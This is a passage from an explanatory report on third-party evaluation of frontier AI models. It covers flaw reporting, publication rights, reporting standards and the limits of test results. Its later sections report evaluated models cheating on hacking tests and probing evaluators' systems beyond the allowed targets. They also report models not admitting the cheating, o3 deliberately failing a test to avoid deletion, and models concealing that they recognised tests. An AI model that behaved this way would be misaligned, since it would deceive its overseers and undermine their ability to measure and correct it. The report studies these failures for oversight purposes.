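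These concerns are a weak argument against the legal promise, because a company could still sue anyone who caused harm or broke the rules. They are a stronger argument against protecting testers' accounts, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to block someone and usually knows little about them. To address this, the proposal suggests that a university or research body could vet testers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people who had lost their accounts. Vetting would slow testers down and could exclude people without a recognised institution behind them, but someone other than the developer would decide who may test a model.

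### How a flaw reaches the developer

A tester who finds a fault also has to report it to somebody who can fix it. Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security flaws had seven fields, while the one from MITRE, an American research organisation, had 53. Researchers often did not know that the forms existed or which one to use, and some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

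The problem is worse when one fault affects several companies. There is little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors, so whoever finds it has to fill in a different form for each company.

After consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free system that can send one report to many recipients. It accepts reports of any "flaw", which they define as a condition that allows a model to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

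Suppose a researcher discovers that adding a certain string of characters to a question makes three companies' chatbots explain how to disable a building's fire alarms. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next.

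The researcher then identifies the models, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher who has more detail can fill in up to 30, giving information such as the exact version and whether they used a website or a programming interface. Most existing forms collect only the model's name.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The system does not store reports by default, so the researcher can download the report without sharing it. The researcher can also choose to send it to recipients from a suggested list. In this case the list would include all three developers, and might include an incident database and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with shared security flaws. The system sends the report by email or directly into the recipients' software.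 Each developer's staff then try to reproduce the flaw and decide how urgent it is.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing the system, and several organisations have agreed to receive its reports. But the system is voluntary, and developers do not have to fix a reported flaw or even reply. A shared system could also spread details of an unrepaired flaw if it did not control who received them. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found, but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also regard legal protection for testers as essential, since an easier form does not help someone who is afraid to admit what they did to find the flaw.

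## What should a report contain, and who decides what is published?

Testers who work without the developer's agreement can usually publish what they like, but invited evaluators often need the developer's permission to publish. Many readers will see only the developer's summary of an invited evaluation.

### Where findings appear

An outside evaluation is most visible when it appears as a paragraph in the developer's system card. The card comes out with the developer's own results on launch day, when journalists and customers are paying attention. But the developer decides how long the paragraph is and which numbers it includes. For example, OpenAI summarised METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol without including any of METR's three estimates.

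An evaluator has more room to disagree with the developer in its own report. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR states that Anthropic did not adequately support its February 2026 conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had also read the unredacted version of another Anthropic report, so it could discuss the redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Other evaluators use such reports more, but few people outside the field read them closely. Ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) said that policymakers lack the time and technical background for more than a high-level reading.

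Academic papers usually describe methods in the most detail, but they are slow to appear. The Gender Shades paper came out the year after its tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a paper that takes a year may describe a model that is several releases old.

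A leaderboard is quick to read and covers many models, but it often reduces each evaluation to a model, a benchmark and a score. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The score comes from a version called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. Someone who compared it with another model's score on the full benchmark would be comparing results from two different tests.

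A private memo to a company or government can include everything, even working attack methods. But the public learns nothing from it, and other researchers can't correct its mistakes or reuse its methods.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. It called the excerpts illustrative. Their rules differ, so they seem to come from more than one contract.

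Confidential information covers almost anything the tester learns about OpenAI's products, technology, research, finances or customers, as well as the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Information is exempt if it is already public, or if the tester already had it or properly obtained it from someone else.

Under the stricter excerpt on publication, testers may use their work for research and teaching only if the use is noncommercial, discloses nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the planned publication date, everything that model produces, and any work the tester created with it. The definition also covers individual versions and snapshots, so results from an earlier checkpoint or a helpful-only version stay confidential after the model launches.

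The looser excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results from the public version without written approval. They still need approval for results from any other version. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential as long as they remain trade secrets.

Suppose a tester finds in May that a checkpoint falsifies its records in 4% of runs, and OpenAI launches a later version in June. Under the looser terms, the tester can repeat the test on the launched model and publish the new figure immediately, but must get OpenAI's approval or wait at least two years to publish the 4% figure. Under the stricter terms, the tester needs approval to publish either figure. Without the earlier figure, readers can't tell whether the fault was worse before launch, or whether OpenAI did anything about it.

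The excerpts allow disclosures that a law or court requires, but contain no exception for a tester who wants to warn a regulator voluntarily. Other parts of the agreements may include one.

### Why an unused veto matters

OpenAI says it reviews outside work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. METR's Sol report was also reviewed without changes to its conclusions, but METR still cautioned against treating the test as formal oversight.

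A developer's right to approve a report can influence what the evaluator writes before the developer reads it. An evaluator who expects an argument over a doubtful finding may omit it or soften the wording without being asked. Approval also takes time, and a report that appears a month after launch gets less attention.

Readers also see only the reports that are published. If a company approved eight reports and blocked the two most damaging, the public would get too favourable a picture even if all eight were accurate. Under OpenAI's definition, a tester whose report was blocked might not be free to say that it existed. The right to disclose redactions, which evaluators won in the 2026 embedded pilots, is therefore valuable even when they can't disclose the redacted material.

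Negotiations over these rights were tense. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both still wanted strict control on October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8.

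Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. A firm new to the work needs Anthropic's approval for its reports until it is familiar with the company's models. A new firm may well make more mistakes, but its weaker reputation also gives it less bargaining power if it disagrees with Anthropic. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

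### The case for some review

Developers have several reasons to read a report before publication. Anthropic mentions that it might reveal information that could help malicious actors, or commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training. The companies also fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A review can also catch errors, such as a tester misunderstanding which version of a model they were using.

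Many evaluators accept part of this case. UK AISI describes a Canadian government institute's argument for maximum transparency, which still allows "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards and methods for defeating safeguards, because publishing them could enable misuse or let the questions leak into training data. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should state what kind of use the test represents, since a result for typical users may not apply to skilled attackers.

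A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. The amount of computing power a company uses for a training method is useful to a competitor, but it may also help an evaluator judge how quickly dangerous abilities will arrive. Anthropic said that its heavy redactions to METR's October assessment removed information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss as a result.

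Kalkar and colleagues write that nobody has established how much protection proprietary information needs. Too little would discourage companies from giving access, and too much would let them suppress findings. Their proposal is to give different readers different versions:

- The company and a body that oversees evaluators would get the full report. A regulator or court would get it too if the company had to correct something.
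- A business that uses the model would get the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's secrets.
- Policymakers and groups that write standards would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
- The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limits.

The company could dispute a finding but not suppress it, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to conclude anything, so a company could not pass by withholding information. The public statement would contain less than METR often publishes now, but publication would not depend on the developer's willingness to release it. Most of the bodies this scheme needs do not exist yet.

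The first version of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, dates from December 2025. According to its full title, it sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite it as a sign of growing agreement on those conditions, but they find little discussion of the institutions that would secure them.

### Audit Cards

Other standards cover what a report should contain. Staufer and colleagues propose "audit cards", which would describe the circumstances of a test as well as its results. They use "audit" for any formalised evaluation, so the proposal covers most of the tests that developers and outsiders already publish. An audit card could be a section of a system card.

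A card should justify the evaluators' choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the work. It should also give six types of information. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each type, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

| Type of information | What the report should give | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
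| Auditor identity | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Evaluation scope | What they tested and why, and what would make the result out of date | 1.25 |
| Methodology | How the test worked and how to interpret its scores | 1.15 |
| Resource access | Access to the model, and the computing power, time and money available | 0.35 |
| Process integrity | Who chose the evaluators, who paid them and on what terms | 0.15 |
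| Review mechanisms | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

No report got full marks for resource access or process integrity. Only seven gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave any about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. The information in those three was mostly about the people who supplied human scores for comparison. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their background. None specified what would make its findings out of date.

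The seven reports from outside evaluators did not score much higher than the 13 from developers. They averaged about 1.0 across all the categories, compared with 0.8, and all seven scored zero for process integrity. Independence was their main selling point, yet readers could not learn from them who had paid for the work or how the developer had chosen the evaluators. Some evaluators have since disclosed more. Transluce, for example, was open about payment and access when it announced its pilot with OpenAI.

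The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. Reports with the same score can also differ greatly, because the scale has only three points. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators are already short of the time needed to fill in a card, and that readers may be unable to verify the information in it. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks they examined, only two required or recommended that evaluators report their access and resources.

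### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote a more technical standard for benchmarks that test a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. The result is a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat the test relates to, with an example question and the results that would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability
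- the number and type of questions, and how people or models marked the answers
- the exact version of the model, its safeguards and the elicitation methods
- the scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs
- a comparison with human performance, or a reason for leaving it out
- the conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before launch, and any notable disagreement among them

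A developer that can't safely publish a detail should show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement about it in the report. Readers then don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were published before STREAM. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have disproved its conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped to write STREAM, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment before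 finalising them.

A missing detail can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggested no progress. The models had to pick a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models were already near its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result.

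Reed and colleagues also added the human scores that were missing from Google's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology scores are not directly comparable, because the experts took that test in a harder format than the model did.

STREAM grades the reporting and not the test. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a poor benchmark.

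### Records that readers can compare

To compare models, readers also need reports from different sources to describe tests in the same way. Reuel and colleagues built a public database that puts results from leaderboards, evaluation software and other contributors into standard records. It matches different names for the same model and links each score to a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. It also shows whether the record includes enough settings to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports disagree. One view lists the missing settings for researchers, and another gives policymakers a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

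The database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks when Reuel and colleagues described it in June 2026. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. The settings most often missing were the maximum output length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In these cases, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

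For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a score against. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for random variation between runs. The database depends on what its software can collect, so it may count a setting as missing if a developer mentioned it only in a footnote.

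### One finding, written twice

The following example is invented, including the evaluator. The first version is typical of a system card:

> An external organisation tested an early version of the model on cybersecurity tasks and found that it performed similarly to our previous model.

The second version supplies the missing information:

> Harbour Lab, a non-profit we selected, tested our March 3 checkpoint over six working days. We paid no fee but provided $40,000 of free model use. The model we are releasing had three more weeks of training, and Harbour Lab has not tested it. The testers could see the checkpoint's answers but not its reasoning, and its safeguards were on. They set 60 tasks, such as finding a password in a file and using it to reach a second computer. Each model had five attempts of up to two hours at each task, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. The checkpoint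 succeeded in 126 of 300 attempts (42%) and our previous model in 117 (39%). For similar tasks in general, the checkpoint's rate is plausibly between 31% and 53%. Five security professionals succeeded in 55% of their attempts. The checkpoint refused 45 attempts and the previous model refused six. Leaving out refusals, the rates are 49% and 40%. If the checkpoint had succeeded in every attempt it refused, its rate would have been 57%. We decided before the test that 60% would require stronger safeguards. We reviewed Harbour Lab's report and removed details of two tasks, which Harbour Lab says did not affect its conclusions. It considers the result inconclusive because of the refusals and the short testing period, but we consider it sufficient for release. The result will no longer apply if we give the model new tools.

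Both versions are accurate, but a reader of the first would probably think the new model is no better at hacking than the old one. The second gives good reason to suspect that it is better, and shows that nobody outside the company has tested the version on sale.

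## How well do test results support the claims made from them?

In the Harbour Lab example, the developer treated 126 successes in 300 hacking attempts as good enough evidence to release a later version of the model. That score only describes what one checkpoint did in one set of tests. To release the model, the developer also had to believe that it could not do much better and that it was safe to sell, and both beliefs depend on assumptions that the score cannot confirm.

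Even a claim about what a model did on a test is sound only if the scoring program worked, the record names the right version of the model, and the model solved the tasks rather than finding a way around them.

A single genuine success proves that a model can do a task at least occasionally. However many times a model fails, evaluators can conclude that it lacks an ability only by assuming that they gave it good tools and enough attempts, that it neither refused nor held back, and that the tasks cover the ability in question. Harbour Lab's checkpoint refused 45 attempts, so the assumption about refusals was false in that case.

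Whether a model is safe to release also depends on facts outside the test, such as who will use it, what they will try, whether the safeguards will stop them and how much harm a failure would do. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. Some tests also deliberately use a different setup from the one the public gets. For example, UK AISI has run hacking tests with internet access on and the developer's filters off to find the most a model can do.

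### Matching the test to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University guide for policymakers, recommend asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Some claims concern things that a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. Others concern abstract qualities, such as intelligence, and need much more evidence. The guide lists five kinds of validity to check:

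- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its scores agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended ability, and not something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- External validity: would the result hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the result, and does it put some groups at a disadvantage?

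Salaudeen and colleagues apply these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialist questions across the sciences, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives very little support to the claim that the model can reason like a graduate in general. To support that claim, researchers would need to show, for instance, that GPQA scores predict performance on logic puzzles or real graduate exams.

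The score is the same in all three cases, so a company can make a result sound much more important just by describing the ability differently. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of GPQA subjective, and another reader might rate the second claim more generously. But a mismatch between result and claim can have legal effects, since the EU's AI Act uses benchmark performance when it classifies models by risk. The guide proposes requiring developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses a model in a field like healthcare.

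OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) applies a similar idea to the design of tests. Much of its advice concerns the "harness", the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. The right harness depends on the claim the test is meant to support.

| Claim | Setup it needs | Risk of using the wrong setup |
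|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have | The model looks weaker than it is |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set chosen beforehand | The difference comes from the setup and not the models |
| The safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack by a defined kind of attacker, within a stated budget | A weak attack makes the safeguards look too good, and too large a budget exaggerates the danger |

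The playbook asks evaluators to report which of these claims they are testing, along with the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks they made for distorted results. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. That makes sense for OpenAI's models, because customers use them in Codex. The playbook also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents, but this might favour models OpenAI has trained to work with it.

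The playbook does not settle how to test whether a model tends to deceive people or pursue its own goals. OpenAI leaves this to later work, although many of the hardest questions about releasing a model are about such tendencies.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer asks a medical chatbot 1,000 questions about drug doses and it never recommends a dangerous one. If p is the chance of failure on each question, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

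(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If people then asked the chatbot about doses ten million times, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 dangerous answers. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out 0.3% at that confidence level. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about three million trials without a dangerous answer.

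The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the trials are independent. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. A developer who writes 50 questions and rewords each 20 times has 1,000 trials but may learn little more than from 50, for which the bound is about 6%.

The most important assumption is that the test cases resemble real use. The chatbot might fail only in long conversations, where it loses track of the patient's weight. If these make up 5% of real use and it gives a dangerous answer in 10% of them, ten million uses would produce 50,000 dangerous answers, well above the supposed upper bound. If the developer tested only short conversations, it could run a million trials without seeing one failure.

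The formula is even less useful when attackers are involved, because they look for inputs that make the model fail and then use them repeatedly. An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and if no ordinary user would type it, it has almost no effect on the average failure rate.

### Weak elicitation

A low score may reflect a poor test setup. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have shown what the models did with that budget but understated the most they could do.

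The harness also affects the results. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own simulated networks when the harness used "compaction", which preserves the important information from earlier steps as a task gets longer. An evaluator who left out compaction would have underestimated the model.

The remedy is for evaluators to try harder and report how much effort they made. The playbook recommends presenting the score as a lower bound if performance is still improving when the budget runs out. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. If a model breaks into a test system in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $30, an attacker who can keep trying would pay about $1,500 on average for a successful break-in.

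Tests of safeguards need the same effort. AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness around the universal jailbreak they found for GPT-5.5. The harness inserted the jailbreak into each conversation and kept it there even after the safeguards blocked a request. A tester who only typed prompts by hand might have concluded that the attack was less serious.

Elicitation has no natural end point. A team that stops after two weeks can't know what a third week would have revealed, so claims that a model cannot do something are always provisional.

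### Leaked and broken questions

If test questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. OpenAI calls both problems contamination, and considers public and reused benchmarks the most exposed. Even a leading developer's tests can have this problem. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench depended partly on a flaw it recalled.

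The playbook recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. But new tasks are expensive, and outsiders can't inspect private ones for mistakes.

Mistakes in benchmarks are common enough that OpenAI treats them as a standard risk. A wrong answer in the marking guide, a missing file, or scoring that requires details the question doesn't specify can make a model look worse than it is. A model can look better than it is when a programming task includes the project's revision history and that history contains the correct fix. Correcting a benchmark can therefore raise or lower a model's score.

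### Models that exploit the test

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models broke the rules of AISI's hacking tests. In each test, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and it may hack only certain targets. AISI counted any attempt to find the string by going outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

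An AI monitor read the full record of each run and labelled attempts to cheat. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. The monitor can still miss attempts, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for each model, over 475 runs.

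| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Even if the runs were fully independent, chance could move each rate by two or three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI's figures in the GPT-5.6 system card had put Sol below GPT-5.5. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and AISI suspects the cheating rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

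The models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets, and probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

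When asked about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably reveal the cheating either, because they often cheated without discussing it. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

To guard against cheating by models, AISI has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It says that, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has reported. But reading transcripts is slow, and AISI worries that evaluators under pressure to keep up with releases will not have time for it.

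Transcript review can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, at roughly 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the test, the estimate fell to about six hours, according to OpenAI. For GPT-5.6 Sol, estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and transcript review did not produce a reliable measurement.

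### Why ability is getting harder to measure

Besides cheating, METR finds the best models hard to measure because it has been running out of tasks that they fail. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly every task in the test, so few failures remained to show its limit. METR had also timed people on fewer of the longest tasks and often had to guess how long those tasks would take people.

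The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

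The long-term trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizon measured for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, that could affect the trend too, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

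In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, though scores had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

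A program can check whether code works, but an expert has to judge a research plan or an evaluation design. This takes longer and produces fewer scores, and experts can disagree. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Developers also find it easier to train models on work that a program can check, so progress on that work may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

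METR's tasks leave out other parts of ordinary work. In January, METR pointed out that the tasks were all self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involved going back and forth with a person. METR therefore thought there was no right answer to whether a model with a three-year time horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project.

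Models may do much worse at ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based time horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam's benchmark figures were extrapolated from another index, not measured directly by METR. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set, though people disagree about what the difference means.

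### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. On a test of ability, the model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described by O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and came across a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

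Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark whose authors include UK government researchers, notes that a model may behave badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. An evaluator who finds that a model recognised a test therefore can't assume which way the result is biased.

Evaluators look for this awareness mainly by reading the model's reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to O'Brien, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very few open mentions of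 being tested, and treats that count as a lower bound.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, described in OpenAI's playbook, shows how a model's suspicion that it is being tested can complicate a good result. Apollo let the model know that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The high scores could mean that the model had no inclination to underperform, or that it answered well because it suspected a test.

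Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to check whether its behaviour depends on suspecting a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed o3's remarks about being tested, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such remarks in another set of runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites these results as evidence that o3 behaved significantly worse when it did not suspect a test.

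Other models may not react this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar edits to open-weight models and found small effects at most. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A result may therefore still be right when the model recognised the test, but the evaluator has to check. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

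### Would deeper access help?

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can no longer test reliably for deception with black-box access. It wants them to have at least the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model further and a view of its internal activity. It also wants developers to let them use "steering", which means altering the internal activity while the model runs. Anthropic used steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to suppress patterns associated with recognising a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo's general rule is that outsiders should get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff needed for a test, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it.

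The best evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit its awareness of being tested comes from Mythos Preview. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found unspoken signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. An outsider who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but its argument doesn't depend on its motives. A more serious problem is that nobody knows the right answer to check the 6.5% against. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to solve this with a specially prepared model whose answers carry a marker of awareness, giving researchers a label for each case. A detector that works on such a model might still fail on an ordinary one.

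Steering results are also hard to interpret. The same paper cites an earlier study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of steering's effect on safety-related behaviour depended on the model. If a model behaves worse after steering, it may no longer be detecting a test, or the steering may have disturbed something else.

Deep access does not guarantee a clear conclusion either. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Apollo thinks companies can protect their secrets by having outsiders work in isolated test environments, though it admits that researchers have not settled the technical details.

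Better access also doesn't make test cases more like real use. O'Brien therefore recommends both better access before release and stronger monitoring after it. If a developer randomly sampled 100,000 uses of the medical chatbot and found no dangerous answers, the upper bound on their rate would fall to 0.003%, or 300 in ten million. The sample would also include long conversations in their true proportion. But the developer would still have to recognise dangerous answers, and a patient might follow one before the developer found it.

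## Do developers act on what evaluators find?

Finding a fault makes a model safer only if someone fixes it, restricts access to the model, or warns its users. Most outside evaluators can't order a developer to do any of these.

### The Belfer Center study

Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* on November 18, 2026. In it, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that developers act on what evaluators find. They gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations on frontier models. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026, and the four researchers identified 1,120 distinct findings in them.

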